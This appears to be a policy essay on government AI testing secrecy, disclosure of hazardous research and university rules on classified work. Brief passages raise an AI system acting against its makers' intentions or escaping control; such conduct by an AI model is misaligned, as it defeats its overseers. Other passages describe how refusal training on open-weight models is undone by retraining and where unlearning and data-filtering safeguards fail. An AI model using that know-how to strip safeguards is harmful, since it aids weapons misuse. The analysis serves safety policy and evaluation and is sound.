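CAISI used to publish some of its assessments, so professors without clearances could read and criticize them. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the order. The story, available from the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people, who said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the entire administration was working closely together, but her quoted reply did not address the halt.

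Later reporting supports the Journal's account. Transformer reported in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the center was still not publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. Officials had linked the halt to carrying out the order, which suggested it would be temporary, but by November it had lasted five months.

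The administration had already limited what the public could learn about CAISI's work. The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, and Reuters could not find out why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order.

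Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle for control. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. OpenAI wanted CAISI strengthened. CAISI kept testing models for the government, so the halt affected the public and outside researchers more than the agencies.

By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

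University bans played no part in these decisions. The government could have kept publishing some results without letting any professor into a secure room.

### What secrecy costs

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu argued for outside checks in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. She objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch errors. If the benchmark measured how well a model finds flaws in software but not whether it could carry out a long attack without help, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and outsiders could not notice the omission.

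The administration has not published a detailed defense of the secrecy, though the order cites new national security concerns. Some of its reasons can be inferred. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to stay just below the threshold and avoid a review. Questions based on the NSA's own knowledge might reveal unpatched software vulnerabilities. The order also promises to protect companies' intellectual property, and some companies would not hand over models without that protection.

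These are good reasons to hide the test items and perhaps some of the scores, but much weaker reasons to hide how agencies will report results or which kinds of hacking the tests cover. Companies that take part will learn at least some of the rules, while the public, which has to rely on the results, will not.

Liu proposes keeping the tests secret but adding independent reviewers with clearances. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors, and names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two centers that universities do not run. These centers have secure facilities and experience with the agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that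 the extra step would take time and money.

The weakness of her proposal is that these centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the NSA, whose benchmark they would be checking. Their reviewers would probably catch technical mistakes but might be less willing to challenge the purpose of the tests. MIT's experience with Lincoln Laboratory shows the risk, since the university could not get the classified evidence it needed to investigate its own employees.

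Under the proposal, MIT and Carnegie Mellon would contribute to the testing without changing their campus rules, which already allow secret work at these two centers. Most students and foreign professors would still be excluded from the work.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none. Without criteria, a university hospital or a campus security team cannot tell whether it could qualify for early access to a model.

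UK AISI is evidence that a government body can work with intelligence agencies and still make some findings public. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from CAISI.

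Resources explain part of the difference. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts the American budget, $10 million a year, at about one-eighth of the British one. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not list. The companies wrote the documents that reported UK AISI's results in these cases, so they had a say in what readers saw.

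The British findings were also easier to publish than nuclear ones. A company can often fix a way around its model's safeguards before the finding is published, whereas a correct detail of a weapon design stays useful to a bomb maker. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against stopping all of CAISI's reports, but it does not justify publishing NNSA's questions.

### Proposals to classify AI research

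Executive Order 14409 makes the government's tests secret but does not restrict what AI researchers may publish. Some policymakers have suggested going further. *Governing AI R&D*, a September 2025 paper by Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether American courts would allow the government to classify research that could make AI dangerous. Mark and Scher call classification a sound policy but do not say that lawmakers should give it priority.

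Under one scheme, Congress would let certain agencies classify particular kinds of AI research, whoever did it, and publishing that research would carry penalties like those for publishing other secrets. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, whose category of Restricted Data already covers private research on nuclear weapons.

Mark and Scher note that no non-state group is known to possess a nuclear weapon and think secrecy may have helped, though they acknowledge that much of the basic science was public before the Second World War. But a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Scarce materials would add less to the protection that secrecy gives AI methods, although the chips needed to train the largest models could be a similar barrier.

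Their historical example is about scientists who kept secrets voluntarily. Around 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded fellow physicists to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The episode is good evidence that withholding a result can matter, but weaker evidence for a classification law, since these physicists acted before the government required them to.

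The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat academic AI research as protected speech, because many precedents protect academic freedom. Corporate research would probably be protected too, but perhaps less strongly. An order forbidding a professor to publish would be a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

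A paper that told readers how to release a particular poison might meet that test. A paper on a more efficient way to train models would be much harder to suppress, because it would cause harm only if someone else used the method to build a model and then misused it or lost control of it. Mark and Scher recognize that the scheme might depend on persuading a judge that an AI system acting against its makers' intentions is the required kind of threat.

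In the closest case about software, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method he had developed as an academic project, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export license. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that his software was speech. The appeals court distinguished between source code, which people can read, and the machine instructions produced from it. The case ended without a binding precedent, so courts could still disagree about AI software.

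Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a law to create the scheme and that an executive order would not be enough, because courts expect clear legislation before an agency takes on such important powers. They also warn that agencies write rules slowly while AI methods change quickly, so researchers might have moved on to other methods by the time an agency finished listing the dangerous ones.

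Universities that refuse classified work would find such a law harder to avoid than any contract. Stanford's three tests and Harvard's ban apply when an outsider offers money or information on restrictive terms. A professor who used private gifts and public data would not have accepted such terms, but could still produce a result that the law made secret. The 1985 directive on fundamental research would not help, because it names classification as the proper means of control and allows restrictions set by statute.

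The university would then hold secret information without approved rooms or computers for it, and perhaps without a facility clearance. Foreign students would have to leave the project. At Stanford, a doctoral student whose thesis became secret should not receive a degree for it. MIT's 2002 committee faced a milder version of this problem when Congress limited who could work with dangerous pathogens, and it suggested that MIT might one day decide to leave the field.

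A university could also move the research to a special laboratory, if it had one, or go to court. Its professors would have a better First Amendment claim than a company's engineers, and if judges agreed, a classification law might restrict companies more than campuses. Otherwise, university rules against classified research would mean that researchers who wanted to stay in the field had to join government laboratories or cleared companies.

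The number of people affected would depend on how Congress defined the dangerous research. A law limited to a few well-described methods would affect few professors and be more likely to survive a court challenge. One that covered general methods of training AI models could affect much of a computer science department, and the government would struggle to show that each suppressed paper posed an immediate threat.

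## Hazardous AI research that is not classified

Most testing of AI models for biological dangers, and much of the testing for hacking ability, uses no classified information. Researchers write the test questions from journal articles, public software tools and their own laboratory experience. They need no security clearance, unlike the government staff who test models on nuclear weapons or for CAISI in classified settings. No official has classified the researchers' results either, so a university's ban on classified research does not apply. The researchers decide what to publish, and their choices have differed in recent studies.

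### A public test of dangerous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer hacking and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Governments and AI companies were already testing models for dangerous knowledge but kept their tests private, so outside researchers had no common way to tell whether a safeguard worked.

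Of the 21 institutions listed in the paper, 15 are universities, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Arizona State. The others include the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics; the data company Scale AI; and the defense contractor RTX BBN Technologies. Universities with some of the country's strictest rules against secret research had people working on a project about weapons of mass destruction. However, an affiliation shows only where an author worked or studied, not that the university reviewed the project.

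A question about how to make a particular weapon could itself help someone make it. The group therefore asked academics and consultants to work out what an attacker would need to do, and then to write questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part or is closely related to it. For example, published research on making known viruses spread more easily is a step toward designing new ones, so a model that knows this research well is more likely to be useful for designing new viruses. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000.

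The group asked experts to flag any question they considered sensitive, and dropped those questions. Most of the worry was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those fields. Outside lawyers then helped the group check the set against export control rules.

The group removed 122 biology questions, kept them private, and used them to test whether the milder public questions were a fair substitute. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the models, which suggests that the substitute was fair. Outsiders cannot repeat this check because they cannot see the private questions. The group had complained that private tests hold back research, and its own private questions do the same on a smaller scale.

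The group also designed the benchmark to measure unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. On hazardous texts, the group's method pushes the model's internal activity toward the pattern that appears when someone tells the model it is a novice, while on ordinary texts it penalizes any change from the original model. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a small model, fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on the hacking questions. Guessing would score 25 percent on either set. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5 to 57 percent.

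The method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. It did not stop someone who had downloaded a model from retraining it on the removed material.

Researchers still use the benchmark, although it has shrunk. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, describes a version with about 1,270 biology questions, 1,990 on hacking and 408 on chemistry, roughly 500 fewer in total than before.

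### Filtering what a model learns

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the model from learning it in the first place. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a copy can undo that training with at most a few hundred more training steps.

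The ten authors worked for EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open AI models, or UK AISI, a government body. Two of the UK AISI authors also belonged to the University of Oxford. A cloud computing company donated the chips for developing the filter.

The filter has two stages. A program first accepts any document that contains fewer than two words from a list of biological terms. A small language model then checks the remaining documents and rejects those that look hazardous. The group also tried a stricter version that rejected every document with two or more of the listed words, which removed between 8 and 9 percent of the documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

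The group trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It tested them on the WMDP biology questions, but first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. On a harder version, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

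A filtered model could still use the dangerous information if a user pasted it into a question or the model could find it by searching. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination the group tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld what they call their dataset of filtered pretraining data. They probably mean the documents that the filter removed, which would be a convenient collection of hazardous texts. Their results give a reason to withhold it, since they argue that an attacker who wants to retrain a filtered model may find good training texts harder to get than computing power, citing the cost of producing the WMDP material.

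It is less clear how much withholding the collection achieves. The filtering code is public, and the whole run took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips, so a well-equipped group could assemble a similar collection from public data. Withholding it mainly stops people with less money or skill. Li and colleagues had chosen a middle option for the 24,453 biology papers behind their unlearning work, which researchers could get by registering and applying.

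### From written tests to the laboratory

Written tests have become harder. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting of SecureBio and others published in April 2025, has questions written by experts and uses images as well as text. Leading large language models (LLMs) now outperform experts on several biology tests. But such tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues explain in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). An expert can recognize a chatbot's wrong answer and ask a better question, but a beginner often cannot.

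Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory biology. The 153 participants had little experience in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had to figure out how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

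Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The difference is too small to be meaningful. With AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent without it, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

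The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but cannot rule out a moderate one. Its designers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core sequence, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that several companies have since restricted their systems because they could not rule out that a model might help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon.

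Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in a laboratory there. Ten of the twelve authors worked at Active Site, one worked for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one was independent. The industry's Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders paid for the trial. Advarra, a company that reviews research on human subjects, gave ethical approval.

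No author gave a university affiliation, although the team advertised for participants at local universities, 81 percent of participants were undergraduates, and four people at Johns Hopkins helped with the study. A ban on classified research would not have prevented a university from hosting the study, because it was not classified. Active Site may have been able to set up a laboratory for 153 beginners faster than a university could, or may have faced fewer objections to doing so.

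Hong and colleagues reduced the hazard mainly through experimental design. They used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out a real procedure from start to finish. They then published the results, the analysis code and the registered plans. Their data availability statement does not include the participants' conversations with the chatbots, which would show what advice helped and what misled people. Either privacy or the hazard would be reason enough to withhold them. An advisory board of ten people, including experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication.

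### How researchers decide what to withhold

Each of these groups arranged its own review because government review covers little of this work. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) count six federal policy documents on dangerous biological research since 2012, followed by an executive order in May 2025. Review under these policies applies only to federally funded research and focuses on work with listed pathogens. A foundation-funded test of a chatbot can easily fall outside both limits.

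Atanda and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, wrote the framework for RAND's own center on biological threats. The framework is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They developed its questions from a literature search and consultations with colleagues, and tried them out on existing RAND projects.

Researchers first complete a form while writing the proposal. They say whether the project might discover a new hazard, create a new example of a known one, or make one worse. If so, they describe who could misuse the information, how severe the harm might be, what would reduce it, and what benefits would be lost without the research. The form usually takes less than half an hour, and a project without such risks passes quickly.

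If the project goes ahead, researchers complete a longer, 16-question form within eight weeks of starting and no later than halfway through. In part of it, they rate the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 5. Reviewers combine the ratings into one score for likelihood and another for consequences, then use a grid to assign the project to a risk group based on the two scores. The researchers complete both forms again at the end, before publishing, because a project can produce unexpected hazards.

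| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research; no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research; publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research; share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls into the intermediate group. Li and colleagues did roughly what the framework recommends for that group when they published their benchmark without the 122 sensitive questions, as did O'Brien and colleagues when they withheld their filtered data.

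The grid is weakest for disasters that are unlikely but enormous, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose misuse of a result would kill a million people. A 1 percent chance of misuse means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 0.01 percent chance means 100. Both chances get the lowest likelihood score, so the grid treats the two cases alike. Many worries about AI and biology are of this kind, and the framework recommends calculating their expected harm directly.

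The framework also leaves the final decision with the organization that did the research. Its leaders may convene an independent review entity, made up of inside and outside experts, when a case is new, severe or hard to judge, but the experts only advise. This is better than leaving the decision to a single researcher who wants to publish, but an organization that wants credit for a striking result has a similar interest in publishing.

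The high-risk option may be difficult to carry out. One expert RAND consulted observed that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when only people with a need to know are supposed to receive it. A researcher who shares a finding with selected people therefore has to be prepared for it to spread.

### Why openness policies mostly permit it

University openness policies mostly concern restrictions that sponsors impose, and the rules at Harvard, MIT and Stanford do not require professors to publish everything they know. A researcher who chooses to leave a dangerous method out of a paper does not violate the rules against sponsor control.

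Arizona State University's policy on classified research commits the university to complete freedom to publish, but it also states that the university's research policies do not prohibit "self-imposed restrictions based upon the professional ethics of a particular discipline". This wording may matter for AI because machine learning has less settled customs about withholding research than some other fields. Biologists have debated dangerous experiments since the 1970s, and computer security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. A computer scientist who withheld a training method might find it harder to point to a professional rule. In practice, the university is unlikely to object, since the policy does not require anyone to publish.

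The reasons for resisting a sponsor's secrecy partly apply to an author's secrecy too, because in both cases colleagues cannot check the work. An author could use a hazard as an excuse for hiding weak evidence, just as a company might call an embarrassing result confidential. The main difference is that an author who later decides the danger has passed, or was never serious, can publish what was withheld, while a researcher bound by a contract has to ask the sponsor's permission.

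This difference can be very small. Harvard, MIT and Stanford would all object to a grant agreement that let a foundation block a paper it considered hazardous. But if a professor informally promised to consult the foundation and then followed its advice, the university would have no contract to refuse, and the same material might still go unpublished. In 2002, MIT's faculty committee heard about unwritten arrangements of this kind with sponsors.

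The laboratory trial was a milder case. Two of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the ten-member board that authorized publication. The researchers say that funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct, and two votes in ten are not a veto. A university would still have had to decide whether the board's review was the researchers' own precaution or a sponsor's approval of publication. The simplest solution would be to keep funders off such boards, though the boards would lose some expertise.

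Withholding can also create problems inside a research group. If a professor shows the most hazardous data to two students but not a third, the third may be unable to take part fully, which Stanford's rule is meant to prevent. Export control law could add to the problem. Its exemption for fundamental research depends on an intention to publish, so a researcher who decides never to publish a result about controlled technology may need a license to share it with a foreign student. Universities usually check contracts for this risk, but a researcher's own decision not to publish can also create it.

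### Whether universities should review hazardous results

One argument for university review is that researchers gain from publishing and may not know how someone else could misuse their findings. Atanda and colleagues rely heavily on self-regulation but concede that it can fall short. For the same reasons, universities already require a committee to approve experiments on people or with dangerous organisms, however honest the researcher is. A committee could ask questions before the work starts, when researchers can still choose a safer design, as those in the laboratory trial did. It could also warn students early that part of a project might never appear in a thesis.

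University review would cover privately funded work, which federal oversight misses. The paperwork would be manageable. If researchers on 2,000 projects a year each spent half an hour on RAND's short form, the forms would take about 1,000 hours in total, or half of one person's working year. A university could require the form only in biology, chemistry and computer science.

Finding people who can judge the answers would be much harder. RAND consulted specialists in biology, AI, information security, risk analysis and testing systems by attacking them. Few universities could assemble such a group for the handful of difficult cases they see each year. The framework accepts "I don't know" as an answer to its questions about detecting misuse or tracing who was responsible, because researchers may not be able to answer them. The federal government has not managed this well either. Its National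 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity was supposed to give scientists technical help with difficult experiments. According to researchers cited by Atanda and colleagues, officials rarely consulted it, and it has offered no such help since a 2012 dispute over bird flu research. Reviews under federal rules have been slow and hard to follow.

A committee would also have to read a finding to judge whether it is hazardous, whereas Arizona State's professors can review a classified project without learning its secrets, because they check it against criteria about facilities, students and public need. The university would therefore hold files of its most dangerous findings, with explanations of how someone might misuse them, and would need to guard them as well as a secure laboratory would. Public universities are also subject to open records laws, so a hazard committee's files would need an exemption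 that clearly covered them. Arizona State lists both the state's public records act and a statute on exemptions from it among the sources for its policy.

The most serious objection concerns academic freedom. A university that refuses to let the Pentagon or a company approve papers would be claiming that power for itself. Officials who feared bad publicity could block a paper that embarrassed the university's partners by calling it a hazard. An advisory committee would avoid most of this danger, but a determined researcher could ignore its advice, as could coauthors elsewhere. On a project like the WMDP benchmark, which involved 21 institutions, one university's objection would bind only its own people.

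On balance, there is a strong case for offering researchers advice but a weak one for giving each university a veto. Researchers who want a second opinion currently have to find their own experts, as Li and colleagues and the Active Site team did, and a less experienced group might not know whom to ask. A panel shared by several universities could see enough cases to develop judgment and could keep its files in one protected place. Herzog and colleagues propose a similar standing forum for companies, in which AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The proposal came out of an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar, California, attended by more than 100 people, including university researchers. If such a forum also took questions from academics, a university could send it difficult cases instead of building its own review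 office. However, a forum that depended on AI companies would be a poor judge of a paper that exposed a flaw in one of their models.

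## Five AI safety projects checked against three university rules

A university's secrecy policy can determine where some AI safety projects are done without affecting others. The five projects below are invented but realistic. In each, a professor at Stanford, MIT or Carnegie Mellon wants to do the work on campus.

**A. The open-weight study.** A professor and two doctoral students download an open-weight model to find out which of its internal signals change when it detects a dangerous request. A National Science Foundation grant pays for the work, and they publish everything, including the code.

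**B. The nuclear test.** The Energy Department pays physicists to write questions based on real weapon designs, which are Restricted Data, and to grade AI models' answers.

**C. The biology questions.** A foundation pays biologists to write 500 hard questions about work with dangerous viruses, and attaches no conditions. The biologists publish AI models' scores on the questions but withhold the questions themselves because they could help an attacker.

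**D. The unreleased model.** A company lends a university group an unreleased model and pays a postdoctoral researcher's salary. The contract gives the company 120 days to read each paper before publication and ask the group to remove confidential information.

**E. The cyber test.** The Defense Department pays a group to measure how well AI models break into a simulated computer network. The project is unclassified, but a government officer must approve each paper and only US citizens may take part.

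### The verdicts

The table checks each project against Stanford University's three secrecy tests, MIT's campus rule and Carnegie Mellon University's restricted research policy, as they apply to an ordinary department at each university. It also gives the clause that decides each verdict.

| Project | Stanford | MIT | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open-weight study | Yes: meets none of the secrecy tests | Yes: nobody's permission needed | Yes: no delay in publication |
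| B. Nuclear test | No: results stay secret beyond 90 days | No, unless the provost finds it crucial to education and necessary for the nation | No: all classified research is restricted |
| C. Biology questions | Yes, if the whole group can see them: no sponsor limits publication | Probably: nobody's permission needed | Probably: depends on whether the questions count as "results" |
| D. Unreleased model | No as written: over 90 days, unless the dean of research approves | Probably not as written: sponsors get only a "limited review" | No as written: 30 days to remove confidential information |
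| E. Cyber test | No: approval has no time limit | No, without a provost's exception: approval clause and exclusion of foreigners | No: approval could delay results beyond six months |

The three universities differ less than their reputations suggest, at least in their ordinary departments. They differ more in where a refused project can go. MIT could propose the nuclear test or the cyber test for Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon could move either to its Software Engineering Institute. Stanford has no such laboratory, since its openness rule also covers research at SLAC.

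Stanford's exception for national security data would not allow the nuclear test, because it covers controlled information only when it is peripheral, and the test is based on the weapon designs. At MIT, the physicists could make a good case for national need, but they would struggle to show that work most students are not allowed to see is crucial to MIT's educational mission. MIT's general research policy is another obstacle, because the government's nuclear weapons agency already runs tests like this one. Under that policy, the university should not take on work that properly belongs to government agencies, though it may do some as a public service.

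Carnegie Mellon's professors could join the nuclear test only as consultants or on leave from their departments. The university also expects classified projects never to exceed a small fraction of any unit's research. A single test would fit within that limit, but a permanent program of such tests might not.

The biology questions are the hardest case to interpret. Stanford's limit on delays applies to outside sponsors, so the biologists' own decision to withhold the questions is allowed, although a student could not submit them as a secret thesis. Carnegie Mellon's six-month limit on publication delays applies whoever causes the delay. If the questions are research results, withholding them permanently exceeds the limit, and the project belongs outside the departments. If the results are the models' scores and the questions are only the instrument, the project is ordinary research. The second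 reading is more natural, since examiners commonly keep test questions private to reuse them. Officials would probably never have to choose between the two readings, because they look for restrictions in contracts and the foundation's contract has none.

MIT's policy is ambiguous in a similar way. The provost must approve any project that requires the "imposition of other restrictions on publication or access", but the policy does not specify who has to impose them. It justifies exceptions on the grounds that publishing some sensitive technology immediately would not be good for society, and the biology questions fit that description fairly well. A cautious professor might therefore ask the provost first, and would then have to show that the project was crucial to MIT's educational mission.

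The study of the unreleased model narrowly fails the rules at all three universities. At Stanford, the company would have to shorten its delay from 120 days to 90, or the dean of research would have to approve the longer delay. MIT's standard terms, updated in March 2024, allow a sponsor a limited review for proprietary information and a short delay for patents. They don't specify a number of days, but in 2002 MIT normally expected reviews to end within 90 days.

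Carnegie Mellon allows delays of up to six months, well over the 120 days, but only for securing rights to inventions. A company that wants its confidential information removed gets thirty days, and it may not delay a student's work for academic credit any longer than that. A company that accepted a thirty-day review could probably satisfy all three universities, provided it removed only information it had supplied. It would have to accept that evidence of its model's misbehavior belongs to the researchers.

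In the cyber test, the Defense Department has the right to approve papers and requires participants to be US citizens. If it dropped only the first restriction, Stanford and MIT would still object, because both have rules against excluding people by nationality. Carnegie Mellon's policy on restricted research has no clause on citizenship, so the project would no longer count as restricted there, although other university rules might still apply.

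### Access to unreleased models

If all three universities repealed their rules, the open-weight study would go ahead as before, and the study of the unreleased model would still depend on whether the company agreed to lend it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testers have "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. With "grey-box" access, testers can also see some of the model's internal signals or train it further on their own data. "White-box" access gives them the whole model and can reveal dangerous abilities that questions alone miss. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as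 appropriate for most evaluations.

UK AISI was one of the testers that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A university openness policy cannot explain its short access, because UK AISI is a government body and has no such policy.

Companies have their own reasons to limit access. A tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out features of its design. A tester with a version that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack, and someone who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and software that lets testers examine a model without copying it. They acknowledge some of the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for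 large-scale work. Their proposals are plausible, but the company would bear most of the loss from a leak, so it has reason to be more cautious than they are.

University rules might still matter because they take time to apply. Minnesota's old process for exceptions took about six weeks, far longer than a week of access before a model's release. A small nonprofit whose director can sign a contract the same day has an advantage, even if the university would eventually have agreed to the same terms. A university could avoid this delay by negotiating a standing agreement with a company in advance. The company's 120-day review would also delay publication, so a paper on a model tested just before release would appear months after the public began using it.

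### Clearances and secure rooms

Repealing the rules would do little to help the nuclear test, because the physicists would still need clearances and an approved place to work. The Wisconsin faculty group estimates that each clearance costs $40,000 or more, so clearing a team of five would cost at least $200,000 before they started writing questions. A doctoral student might spend a year and a half of a five-year degree waiting for a clearance.

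Much of the expense of secret research, such as guarding a secure room, is the same whether a university does one project a year or twenty. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has to do well in its sponsors' regular security assessments to keep its Top Secret clearance, which takes trained staff and continual attention. A physics department with one nuclear test can't spread such costs over a steady flow of secret contracts, as a laboratory like that can.

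### Computing power

Most universities can no longer train a leading AI model. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, report that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia. They also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at one time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

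A good deal of research can be done with four GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Academic researchers led 4,851 of the papers in the study, and company researchers led 1,425. The papers most often used Llama models, which are open-weight, the kind of model the open-weight study needs.

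The match between the two figures of four is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers may use four GPUs because four are enough, or because they have only four. A study of published papers also leaves out projects that nobody started for lack of chips. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs, and in a sample of 140 papers that could be checked against first authors' own accounts, 46 percent of those authors said they had used more than the paper stated.

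Model size matters for the open-weight study too. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such chips. The students could examine the smaller model on an ordinary academic budget but would need outside help with the larger one.

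The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource helps by giving American researchers access to computing, and it supported about 900 teams of researchers and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the time on earlier national computing resources, so a professor at Stanford is better placed to get chips than one at a small college. UK AISI has dedicated and priority access to British supercomputers, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

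A shortage of chips explains why few universities build or train large models, but it doesn't explain well where sensitive work is done. In the study of the unreleased model, the company would normally run the model on its own computers, and the nuclear test needs approved computers more than fast ones.

### Pay

In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey of computing departments, reported in *Faculty Salaries*, the median nine-month salary was $131,032 for an American assistant professor and $66,504 for a postdoctoral researcher. An assistant professor paid at the same rate for twelve months would earn about $175,000. UK AISI pays $126,000 to $175,000 in base salary for senior technical roles, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, so government pay is not obviously better for senior people. Postdoctoral researchers, who often do the hands-on testing, have much more to gain by leaving.

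Companies can pay more than either. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that 70 percent of new PhD graduates go straight into industry. People disagree about whether this harms universities. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes critics who think company researchers mainly serve profits, and others who see academia as a thriving part of a booming labor market. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University who has turned down many company offers, told the magazine that corporate opportunities were "significantly" affecting academia.

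Professors seldom leave universities for companies. In CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departures to industry made up only 7.5 percent of the faculty losses that departments reported in 2025, while retirement and moves to other universities made up 77 percent. Recruitment is a bigger difficulty. Declined offers made up 46 percent of the reasons departments gave for unfilled positions. Some of those candidates may have preferred another university, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of company pay. CRA's figures cover all of computing, and the pull on AI specialists is probably stronger.

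Company salaries can draw students away from harmless projects, such as the open-weight study, as easily as from sensitive ones, such as the cyber test. Pay could explain why sensitive work in particular leaves campus only if it attracted people with rare skills, such as experts in breaking into computer systems. That is possible, but CRA's surveys do not separate such people from other computer scientists.

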